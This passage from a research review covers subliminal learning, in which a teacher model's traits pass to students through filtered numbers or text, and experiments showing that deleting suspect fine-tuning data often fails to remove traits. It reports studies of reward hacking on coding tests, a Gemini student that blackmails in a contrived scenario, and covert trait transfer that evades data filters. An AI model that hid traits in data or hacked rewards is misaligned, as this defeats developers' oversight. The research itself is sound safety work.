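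The second difference uses a neutral prompt on both sides. In Qwen2.5-7B and a small Gemma model, the student's shift became closely aligned with the teacher's as training went on. When a student was trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, its shift had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the same directions.

Interventions gave better evidence that the direction causes the behaviour. Adding v(student) to the original model's activations raised its preference for the animal without fine-tuning. Resetting that one component in a fine-tuned student removed more than half of the trait. When the researchers kept the teacher's cat prompt but removed v(teacher) from its activations while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. The researchers got similar results with code and paraphrased text.

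This suggests why the filter fails. Adding a "cat" direction to a model's activations makes it more likely to mention cats, but also shifts its choice of numbers in arbitrary ways that depend on the model's weights. The filter removes every mention of cats and leaves the shifted numbers. The student can match those numbers by learning the direction, which also gives it the preference for cats. A student based on another model should not link the shifted numbers to cats. Consistent with this, steering OLMo with its own directions made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model prompted to have the trait.

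The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues added the direction for each of 16 animals to the original Qwen model, and compared how often this produced the animal with how often students learned the preference from numbers. The two rates had a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction never produced the animal, and students did not learn the preference either. More complex traits than a favourite animal could also transfer. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a pirate persona introduced itself as Captain Jack and talked about rum and treasure.

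The direction does not explain everything, since neither adding nor removing it reproduced the full effect in Qwen. Papers also disagree about teachers that get their trait from a prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitate a steering vector if the researchers applied one to the teacher, but not if they used a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) supports Blank and colleagues. Across 30 students and six traits, the student's average shift had a cosine of 0.63 with the shift that the teacher's system prompt causes. This is strong agreement in direction, but the students moved only 26% of the way along that direction.

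*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also tested the role of a model's arbitrary details by adding random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student. This made transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama. Noise should obscure any meaning in the numbers, so the increase suggests the signal depends on accidental features of the weights.

The steering account partly explains how the theorem could apply to a prompted teacher. Adding a fixed vector to the activations at some layer is equivalent to changing a bias parameter. If a system prompt acts much like a steering vector, then prompting a teacher has much the same effect as the small parameter change that the theorem requires.

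### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Most of the experiments on open models used LoRA, and Nief and colleagues argue that LoRA produced the effect. They varied the rank of the adapter while training Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists of numbers. The original model's rate for cats was 9.5%, while the student's was 10.7% at rank 2, peaked at 39.0% at rank 8 and fell to 1.2% at rank 256. Other animals peaked at other ranks. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, transferred no preference, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of particular settings.

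The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with one of three system prompts in place: Qwen's usual one, which names the model and its maker, a version that names ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, or an empty one. They then tested each student under all three. At rank 32, the students mentioned wolves at these rates:

| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
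|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The high rates appear where the training and test prompts match. The rate of about 19% in the last column is probably the ordinary rate under that prompt, since two differently trained students both show it. However, students trained on numbers from an owl-loving or cat-loving teacher showed almost no preference even when both training and testing used the ChatGPT prompt.

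Nief and colleagues traced this dependence to a few tokens. When they switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect returned. When they switched it on everywhere except that word, very little remained. With an empty system prompt, the effect came mainly from the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. The student had apparently learned to add the trait whenever it processed a token that appeared throughout training.

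This apparent brittleness is only limited reassurance for developers, because training and deployment contexts tend to match. A deployed model normally sees the same formatting tokens in every conversation, and often the same system prompt. A safety test with a different prompt could miss a trait that users would encounter.

The claim about rank has held up less well. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) noted that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a much larger one. They reproduced the inverted U with that shared rate, but when they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the curve fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

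Full fine-tuning did transfer the preference strongly when the dataset grew to 500,000 lists. Repeating the same lists was less effective than adding new ones. Students that saw the same 10,000 lists 40 times acquired the preference slowly, and at the higher ranks they stayed below the level that 25,800 different lists produced in two passes. Penalties that keep the weight changes small worked much like lowering the rank. Without such a penalty, a rank-256 student barely learned the preference from 10,000 lists, but with one it learned the preference about as well as a rank-8 student, or better.

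Feng and colleagues think the cause is a bias toward simple solutions. A student with many free parameters and few examples can memorize the lists. With fewer free parameters or more examples, memorizing is harder, and the simplest remaining way to fit the data is to adopt the teacher's preference. This is still a hypothesis. Their early results suggest that complex traits may need higher ranks.

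For each setting, they report results at the learning rate where the student showed the trait most strongly, excluding students whose answers had become incoherent. This choice favours transfer, so the results indicate how strong transfer can become. A developer who picks the learning rate for task performance might see less of it.

Similar differences in settings may explain a disagreement over optimizers. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not transfer preferences in language models, because a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Nief and colleagues found that plain gradient descent worked about as well as Adam. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, it worked with a much larger learning rate on 100,000 different lists but failed on 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M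 by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, so neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary for transfer.

The negative results do not contradict the theorem, because it does not specify the size of the effect. But they do show that the theorem is little help in predicting transfer in practice. It applies most directly to plain gradient descent on all the weights, where researchers found transfer hardest to produce.

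OpenAI's models are harder to fit into this debate because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them. Cloud and colleagues used that service to fine-tune GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and found strong and consistent transfer, but much less consistent transfer in Qwen. If the service uses a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the strong results are consistent with both Nief and colleagues and Feng and colleagues. If it updates all the weights, the results would show that the effect does not need LoRA, and would suggest that transfer takes less data with OpenAI's models or settings than with Qwen.

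Some of the gap between OpenAI's models and Qwen probably comes from the training settings. Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen at rank 8 and saw transfer for only four animals. Nief and colleagues got 10.9% for owls at that rank and 21.4% at rank 64, compared with 1.3% in the original model. So a weak result at one rank doesn't show that a model resists subliminal learning. The same data can appear safe in one developer's training run and pass on a strong trait in another's, which makes it a problem to certify a dataset as clean without knowing how others will use it.

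### Transfer between different models

Because transfers between unrelated models failed in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, using a teacher from another model family seemed like a simple precaution. Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically on small models that had not yet been trained as assistants. They varied the starting weights, pretraining data and architecture, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

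| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 points |
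| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student gives to the target animal. Even the lowest rates in the middle column are well above chance, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. It does make the effect much larger, and the median increases between unrelated models were small. Some individual runs showed much larger increases, up to 61 points for Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order. The largest of these often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability to predict text. Using a teacher from a different model family therefore looks like a useful precaution against this kind of transfer, but it is not guaranteed to prevent it.

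Tang and colleagues also studied a form of distillation with no teacher-written text to filter. The student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Here the signal was partly visible, because the teacher gave extra probability to animal names even when none appeared in the text. Leaving those names out of the loss sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, although other tokens related to animals may have carried it.

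Text can contain more hints than numbers can. Draganov and colleagues (2026) report that covert sentiment survived data-level defences across model families, but according to Feng and colleagues, later investigators found subtle traces of the sentiment's meaning in the data.

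## Filtering fine-tuning data: experiments in which the behaviour stayed

In the experiments on subliminal learning, researchers planted the trait themselves. A developer usually starts with a finished model that has an unwanted trait and a fine-tuning dataset that may or may not have taught it. In 2026, two teams took traits of this kind, deleted the fine-tuning examples that seemed responsible and trained again, but the traits mostly stayed. Studies of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the task's designers did not intend, have found something similar. Much of this evidence comes from informal reports on research forums and has not been peer reviewed.

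### Seven behaviours of OLMo 3

In an informal report, Rosser and colleagues studied OLMo 3 7B, whose training data are public. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained this model on general data, then "midtrained" it on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, and then applied SFT. Repeating the full SFT for every test would have taken too much compute, so the researchers fine-tuned the midtrained model with a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample with the same mix of categories as the full dataset.

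They picked seven behaviours that were more common after SFT than before it. The model used more bold type, presented both sides of a question, brought up ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaned liberal, gave answers friendlier to the Chinese Communist Party, told upset users that their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests while suggesting something else. Developers would want to keep some of these behaviours, especially refusal, but each one tests whether deleting training examples can control what a model learns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers to 100 questions for each behaviour.

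The researchers then scored every training example for its likely contribution to each behaviour, in four ways:

- a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the example and rated how far it might encourage the behaviour, even indirectly;
- a probe, which is a simple classifier that works on activations, compared the example with artificial responses that showed the behaviour or its opposite;
- an activation method checked whether SFT had shifted the model's activations on the example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour;
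- EK-FAC, an influence-function method, estimated the example's contribution from gradients.

The researchers deleted the top-scoring 10% of examples, and in a second round the top 25%, then retrained from the midtrained model and compared the results with those from deleting the same number of examples at random. For six of the seven behaviours, targeted deletion was generally no better than random deletion. In the one apparent success, filtering with a probe removed the talk of ethical frameworks, but that training run had failed to turn the model into an assistant, and the resulting model scored like the midtrained model on every other behaviour too.

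The most striking case is the phrase "your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Deleting 10% of the examples did not reduce the model's use of the phrase, although the deletion was large enough to include all of them.

### A control with known bad examples

The scoring methods might not work, so Rosser and colleagues tested them on the mixture of risky financial advice and harmless examples described earlier. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 examples it scored highest.

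| Method of choosing what to delete | Bad examples left | Harmless examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 1,942 | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 0 | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly can find bad examples, and deleting those examples works. EK-FAC, the most elaborate method, barely beat chance. It left fewer bad examples than the activation method but twice as much misalignment, so misalignment depends only partly on how many bad examples remain.

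But this control was easier than the real task. Half of the mixture was bad, all of the bad examples came from one source with an obvious theme, and the researchers deleted half of the data. For the OLMo behaviours, they deleted at most a quarter of the data, without knowing how many examples mattered.

That difference could matter, because a small share of the bad examples can be enough to teach a trait. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Training on a random 5% of them, about 295, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on the full set. Deleting the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate only from about 45% to 40%, and deleting a random 20% hardly changed it. Even a perfect ranking of examples might therefore make little difference when 10% or 25% of them are removed,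 and with 100 answers per behaviour, a drop of five points would be hard to tell from noise.

So filtering's failure to beat random deletion is weaker evidence than it looks in the case of a diffuse behaviour such as a liberal lean, which thousands of examples might each be enough to teach. It is stronger evidence in the case of the phrase about feelings. The obvious examples of that phrase were few and the deletion was large, so missed examples don't plausibly explain why the phrase stayed.

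### Did the behaviours predate fine-tuning?

Rosser and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the midtrained model already had most of these behaviours as part of an assistant character, and that SFT made it adopt the character more consistently. The coding-only training mentioned earlier, and similar training on reasoning and science problems alone, brought out most of the behaviours. After this narrower training, the model used bold type and validated feelings less than after the full SFT, and its refusals did not increase.

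The researchers also tried to bring out the behaviours without any fine-tuning. The midtrained model gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time. When they started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, it moved closer to the fine-tuned model overall, and for some behaviours the gap closed completely. A sizeable gap remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that coding data had failed to bring out fully. They also took answers from the published OLMo model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and let the midtrained model continue. It usually showed the behaviour too, except for validating feelings and refusal.

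Two independent tests thus identify nearly the same behaviours as taught in SFT. One of these behaviours, refusal, was also the only one that targeted deletion reduced. When the researchers then put the top-scoring 25% of refusal examples back into the coding-only dataset, refusal returned and was higher than in the model trained without the top 10%. Refusal fits the ordinary picture of data cleaning, in which particular examples teach a behaviour, a judge can find them, and the model learns less of the behaviour without them.

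Validating feelings is harder to explain, because SFT apparently taught it but deleting examples of it didn't remove it. The most obvious explanation is that weaker traces of it stayed in the remaining data, such as a generally soothing manner across many responses that never use the word "valid", although no experiment in the report tests this directly.

A model can also learn a behaviour before SFT from data that could have been filtered at an earlier stage. OLMo's midtraining data included Tulu 3, and the SFT dataset reuses material from that collection, so an example deleted from the SFT data may still have a near copy in the midtraining data. The researchers therefore repeated part of the experiment from a checkpoint that had not gone through midtraining. It needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and then it displayed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering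 worked somewhat better than in the original experiment, especially for validating feelings at 10%. This is consistent with midtraining having supplied part of the behaviour, but the models that scored lower on the behaviours often scored lower as assistants too, so some of the improvement may only reflect worse training.

The same caution applies to the whole study. The low-compute stand-in for SFT gave usable answers 49% of the time, against 98% for the published OLMo model. Anything that makes such an unreliable assistant slightly better or worse at answering will shift all seven behaviours at once, whichever examples the researchers delete.

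### The dispute over bold type

Rosser and colleagues stripped the training data of the double asterisks that mark bold text and left everything else in place. The share of the model's answers that used bold did not fall, even though bold type should be the easiest behaviour to clean, since a program can find every instance.

A reader had Claude attempt a quick replication and got a different result. Removing the bold from the right part of the data helped, but removing it from the coding data alone did not. The reader believed that Rosser and colleagues had cleaned only the coding data, though their report describes stripping the training data in general. The reader also could not reproduce the starting point. The midtrained model used bold in 69% of answers when given a chat format, compared with 29% in the original measurement, perhaps because the test questions differed.

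Neither result is solid. The replication was informal, and the reader warned that it might be wrong in subtle ways. But if 69% is closer to the true figure, the model used bold most of the time before SFT. That would support the view that the behaviour came earlier, and it would also leave a smaller effect for filtering to remove. The bold result is weak evidence until someone repeats it with shared code and questions.

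The OLMo study mostly supports the explanation that the model already had the trait. It also gives some support to the weak-traces explanation, but only in its results on validating feelings. Refusal is a clear case in which finding and deleting the examples works.

### Swapping one teacher's responses for another's

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team started with versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned them on Gemini's SFT data. On a range of safety tests, the results were remarkably close to those of the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. If SFT produces most of a model's safety behaviour, filtering the SFT data is the natural way to remove a bad trait, which gave the team a practical reason to study filtering. The team did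 not extend the claim to other companies' models, and a commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning might be unusually weak on safety.

In June 2026 the same team at Google DeepMind reported in another informal update that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. The team called the results preliminary. Its seven hypotheses roughly match the explanations already introduced.

| Hypothesis | Why the trait would survive filtering | Nearest explanation |
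|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter catches blatant cases and leaves mild ones | Missed examples or weak traces |
| Subliminal learning | The teacher's responses carry its traits with no visible sign | Weak traces |
| Persona from pretraining | Data about the model's identity lead it to adopt a "Gemini" character it already knows | Already in the model |
| Persona from post-training | The remaining responses still fit an assistant that has the trait | Weak traces |
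| Underspecification | No example covers the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Already in the model |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts cause odd generalization whatever the response | None: the signal is in the prompts |
| Locked in by pretraining | Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the trait | Already in the model |

The persona hypotheses build on the idea that training selects the kind of assistant that would be consistent with all the data. A simple calculation shows why a filter might then fail. Suppose each of 10,000 responses is 1% more likely to come from an assistant with the trait than from one without it. A statistician who treated the responses as independent would multiply the odds that the assistant has the trait by 1.01 for each one. Deleting the 734 most suspicious responses would leave 9,266, which together still multiply the odds by about 10⁴⁰. Training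 does not literally work this way, but no reasonable amount of deletion could overcome weak evidence that is spread across all the responses.

The team examined three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The first was negative emotion, which it measured by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong. The second was date confusion, where the model refuses to believe that the year is 2026. The team gave the model 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026 and counted how often it expressed doubt. The third was blackmail, tested in a contrived scenario that gave the model an opportunity to commit it.

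To find the source of the behaviour, the researchers trained the same model, the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash, on responses written by different models. They took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data and made several versions of the responses. One version kept the original responses, which came from two other companies' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another.

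Date confusion and blackmail both appeared with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher, but not with the original OLMo responses. The prompts were identical, so the cause must be in the responses, and pretraining cannot have made these two traits inevitable. Results with Kimi and GLM followed the same pattern, with students scoring higher on a trait when their teachers did.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own prompts to OLMo's, and changing the teacher then made little difference. After training on the same OLMo data, Gemini still showed more negative emotion than OLMo, so pretraining probably contributes, but the team did not determine where the rest comes from.

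The blackmail results also need a qualification. OLMo itself hardly ever blackmailed anyone after SFT, but its reasoning almost never mentioned the opportunity either. A model that isn't capable enough to recognise the opportunity won't take it even if it has the trait, so OLMo is a poor example of a model without the trait. The comparison between versions of Gemini trained on different responses mostly avoids this problem, because they all started from the same pretrained model.

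### Why dropping the same prompts failed

The researchers next looked for the small groups of prompts that mattered most. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts (about 7% of the data) for which either teacher's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 prompts (about 5%) for which either response involved role-play.

For each group of prompts, they trained on Gemini's responses to those prompts and OLMo's to all the others, which was enough to produce the trait. The reverse removed it. But when they deleted the prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, almost nothing changed. The team had seen the same thing when filtering Gemini's own data for negative emotion, and describes it as neighbouring behaviour leaking in to fill the gap.

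Adding up the effects of individual examples can't explain this. If Gemini's date responses are enough to cause date confusion by themselves, their combined effect must be large, and deleting them should reduce the confusion. It might not if the rate of confusion had levelled off, so that the remaining responses were also enough to sustain it. But when the team mixed the two teachers' responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which would not happen if a small share already produced the maximum.

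A better reading may be that direct examples override general impressions. A model that has seen how to answer questions about dates will answer them that way. On this reading, filtering out those examples leaves the model to extrapolate from the other Gemini responses, which suggest an assistant that would doubt the date, whereas replacing them shows it a different way to answer. The team leaves open whether the leakage involves a persona or just generalization from milder cases. It counts the smooth rise as mild evidence for something like a persona, although the literal odds calculation above would predict a sudden switch once Gemini's share passed one half.

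More kinds of data affected blackmail than affected date confusion. Almost every group of Gemini responses that the team added to the OLMo data made blackmail more common, including responses to 89 prompts where one of the teachers had refused a request, less than 1% of the total. The team thinks Gemini tends to treat the scenario as role-play, and that a student that learns this tendency also learns to blackmail. Users ask for role-play, so the student may be learning to blackmail as a side effect of learning something useful. Confirming this would require checking whether the students that stopped blackmailing also became worse at role-play.

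Google DeepMind's team sees its results as evidence against subliminal learning for two reasons. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights, and subliminal transfer is strongest between models that share a starting point. The students also didn't simply copy their teachers, since they showed less date confusion but more blackmail. A further reason is that replacing only the responses about dates, 7% of the total, removed the trait. A hidden signal should be present in everything the teacher writes, so replacing 7% of the responses should remove only about 7% of it.

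This argument applies to the team's experiments but not fully to Gemini's production data. If a close relative of Gemini 3 Flash wrote some of the responses in that data, subliminal learning could have added to the traits in the production model. The traits may also be less specific to Gemini than the framing suggests. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test and found that Google's open Gemma models showed only slightly more doubt about the date than a Qwen model did.

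The evidence suggests that date confusion stayed because the remaining responses contained weak traces of it. Blackmail seems to have stayed because of similar traces or because the trait was carried along with role-play. Negative emotion seems to have stayed partly because of pretraining.

### A controlled comparison of deletion and correction

The Gemini experiment changed the teacher's whole manner of responding to the chosen prompts, so it can't show which feature of the new responses caused the result. Epifano (2026), an independent researcher, ran a more controlled comparison on a known trait in the single-author preprint *Correct, Don't Delete*. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. He then chose some of the bad examples at random and either deleted them or had another model write correct answers to the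 same questions.

| Share of the bad examples changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The untouched mixture gave 28.5%. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the difference at 10% could be due to chance. But deleting half of the bad advice barely reduced misalignment, while correcting half of it cut misalignment in half.

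Part of that gap comes from the fixed training length. Every model trained for 857 steps, so those with deleted examples went over the remaining data more than once. When half the bad examples were deleted, the model still saw bad advice about two-thirds as often as with the full mixture, while correcting half of them cut that exposure in half. Deleting a quarter cut it by only about 14%. Epifano also deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, which restored the size of the dataset. Misalignment fell to 23.1%, between the results for deletion and correction. So correct medical answers help even on new questions, and they probably help more when they replace bad answers, though the extra benefit was clear in only one of two sets of runs.

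When the rewriter paraphrased a tenth of the bad answers but kept their bad advice, the rate was 29.6%, no better than with the untouched data.

Deletion failed in this experiment because thousands of blatant examples remained, and the control by Rosser and colleagues shows what happens when none remain. A filter that misses half of the bad examples can therefore produce results much like those of a filter applied to data that contains only weak traces.

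### Reward hacking without any hacks in the data

A filter for reward hacking can in principle be perfect, because a developer can check whether a solution cheats. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom say in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the Anthropic paper showed that models which discover hacks while training on coding tasks later misbehave in unrelated settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues also reported that misalignment persisted after training only on episodes without hacks.

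That result fits two explanations. Episodes that end honestly may still contain readable reasoning about how to cheat, which developers could catch by changing what the filter examines. Or, because the episodes came from a model that had learned to hack, they may carry a subliminal signal that developers could not find by reading them.

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), an informal report on a smaller experiment, helps more in choosing between them. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three integers, but a test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model could pass all the tests only by writing code that treated those inputs as a special case, which counted as a hack. When a system prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to do this,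 it hacked 28% of the time.

The researchers then built a dataset with no hacks. They sampled ten responses per problem to find honest ones, had a language model screen the results, and checked the dataset by hand, which turned up two or three hacks that the screening had missed. This left 146 examples. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these twice, once with the original system prompt and once without it. They then tested both models on new problems from the same source.

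Training with the system prompt in place reduced hacking, as one would expect. Training on the same responses without the prompt raised hacking well above the starting rate, nearly to the level of a model trained only on hacks with the prompt in place. One commenter objected that the comparison with that model is misleading, because training with the prompt partly teaches a model to hack only when told to. The objection doesn't affect the main finding that training on honest answers without the prompt increased hacking.

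Both models were trained on the same responses, so the training signal must also depend on what the model would have written anyway. The prediction gap introduced earlier gives a simple explanation. With the system prompt, the model is already likely to discuss the tests and learns little from doing so, but the honest ending is somewhat unexpected, and it learns from that. Without the prompt, the model would usually end honestly anyway, but it would be less likely to pay attention to the tests, so training increases that attention. One of the commenters proposed much the same mechanism and added that a model whose reasoning has become more "hacky" will tend to give answers that match it.

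### Leftover reasoning or a hidden signal

The responses do contain readable traces. The researchers found that 50% of them mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In the problem about the smallest integer, the model noted that it could add a condition to work around the faulty test, then wrote a correct function. The labels were correct for every final answer but did not cover the reasoning, which the model also learned to imitate.

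To test for a hidden signal, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Cloud and colleagues had found that subliminal transfer fails between most pairs of OpenAI models, so a purely hidden signal should have had little effect. But training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it in every model tested, and raised GPT-4o's hacking above its starting rate. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after either kind of training, so for them the honest endings had more effect than the reasoning.

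This makes leftover reasoning the better explanation for at least a large part of the effect. The researchers allow that a hidden signal may also contribute in GPT-4o-mini, where teacher and student were the same model and the effect was strongest. Half of the responses did not mention tests at all, and when the researchers drew ten at random, they judged seven to be innocent. Nobody has tested whether those innocent responses would also teach hacking, which is the most important question for filtering. Several commenters asked for the most direct test, training on the code alone with the reasoning removed. The researchers agreed that it would be valuable but had not run it.

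Of the four explanations, the experiment mainly supports missed examples, because the filter checked only the answers, not the reasoning that led to them. Weak traces may also be involved, to the extent that the innocent half of the data contributed. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from 146 examples, one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice version of that task. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

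Filtering may work better during ordinary reinforcement learning. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of methods against reward hacking, tested screening, which leaves flagged responses out of the gradient updates. When the flags came from a monitor with access to the ground truth, the interventions that used them prevented most hacking, and the models performed at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. Less accurate monitors still reduced hacking. The prompt is probably the important difference from the GPT-4o-mini experiment. If a model is trained on its responses under the same instructions it had when it wrote them, its reasoning is mostly text it was already likely to produce, so deleting the hacks removes most of what would have taught it to hack.

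## Finding the responsible examples, and cases where deleting them works

Most traits are harder to check for than reward hacking. To choose which examples to delete, developers need to estimate how much each one contributed to a behaviour. This is called training data attribution. Several methods produce usable scores, and deleting the examples with the highest scores has worked well on some datasets.

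### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and compare, but this takes one training run per example. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model. Suppose training minimizes the average loss over n examples, and someone then gives example z a small extra weight ε. To first order, the trained weights θ shift by

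dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Let φ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer to a test question. The influence of z on the behaviour is then

I(z) = dφ/dε = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and the minus sign is there because training moves the weights downhill. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the shift in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrain the weights and enlarges it where they don't. ∇φ measures how each weight affects the behaviour. If I(z) is large and positive, upweighting z would make the behaviour more likely. Deleting z means setting ε to −1/n, which should change φ by about −I(z)/n.

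*Concept Influence* gives the full derivation, which assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither assumption holds for a large language model. H would also be too large to compute directly, with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, the method that barely beat chance in the test by Rosser and colleagues.

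### Cheaper scores

Gradient similarity leaves out H and takes the cosine between the training example's gradient and the gradient for examples of the unwanted behaviour. A common version, LESS, compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection and adjusts it for the Adam optimizer.

Probes use activations instead of gradients. *Concept Influence* shows that they approximate an influence function. Let v be the direction for a trait, and let a(x, y) be the activations at one layer when the model reads prompt x with response y. If φ is the strength of v in the activations on a test question, then dropping H and the terms that link weights to activations leaves roughly

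v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y is the training response and y′ is the response the model would have given by itself. An example gets a high score if its response has more of the trait than the model's own response, which preserves part of the idea of the prediction gap. A still simpler score, v · a(x, y), saves the cost of generating y′. However, it also gives high scores to responses the model would have produced anyway, from which it learns little. On 1,000 examples, the simplest score took 57 seconds, the difference score 142 seconds and influence functions 1,161 seconds, without counting the work of estimating H.

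A language-model judge reads each example and rates it. It needs no access to the model being trained, but its ratings can only reflect what is visible in the text.

### When many examples each suffice

An influence function estimates the effect of changing the weight of one example. Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out that such estimates can make every example look harmless when many of them could teach the behaviour.

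The curve used earlier, trait rate = 1 − exp(−units / 200), shows how this can also distort a ranking. Suppose half of the test questions depend on 1,000 examples that contribute one unit each, and the other half on 10 such examples. The trait rate is 99.3% on the first half and 4.9% on the second. Because the curve is nearly flat at 99.3%, each of the 10 rare examples has about 141 times the influence of each of the 1,000 common ones. Deleting the 10 highest-scoring examples lowers the overall rate only from 52.1% to 49.7%. The 1,000 examples behind nearly all of the trait have such low scores that small errors in estimating H could rank them below harmless data.

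This argument rests on the formula, not on an experiment, but it fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that training on a random 5% of a bad dataset produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it.

Probes and judges avoid the problem because they score each example by its own content, so 1,000 copies would all get the same high score. But a developer still can't tell from those scores how many examples she has to delete.

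### A few unsafe examples in a large dataset

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, tested gradient similarity on a small number of planted examples. They added 97 unsafe conversations from the ToxicChat dataset to about 41,600 harmless ones, together with 127 in which the assistant responded safely to an unsafe request. A second version used 65 unsafe and 121 safe responses from another dataset, XSTest-Response.

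Comparing training gradients with the model's own harmful answers worked poorly, because most words in a long harmful answer are harmless. The researchers instead had a safety classifier flag fewer than 200 training examples, checked these by hand, and used the confirmed ones as the target. They then deleted the 100 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. The table shows the share of unsafe test prompts that produced an unsafe response. Wildguard is the best of the safety classifiers they used for comparison.

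| Model and unsafe data | No deletion | Wildguard deletes 100 | Gradient similarity deletes 100 | Harmless data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, XSTest | 50% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, XSTest | 100% | 20% | 15% | 70% |

The test sets had only 30 and 20 prompts, so the improvement in the top row comes from two prompts. The XSTest differences are too large to attribute to a few prompts. After deletion, Gemma was safer than a model trained on the harmless data alone, probably because the dataset still contained safe responses to the same kind of unsafe requests as in the deleted examples.

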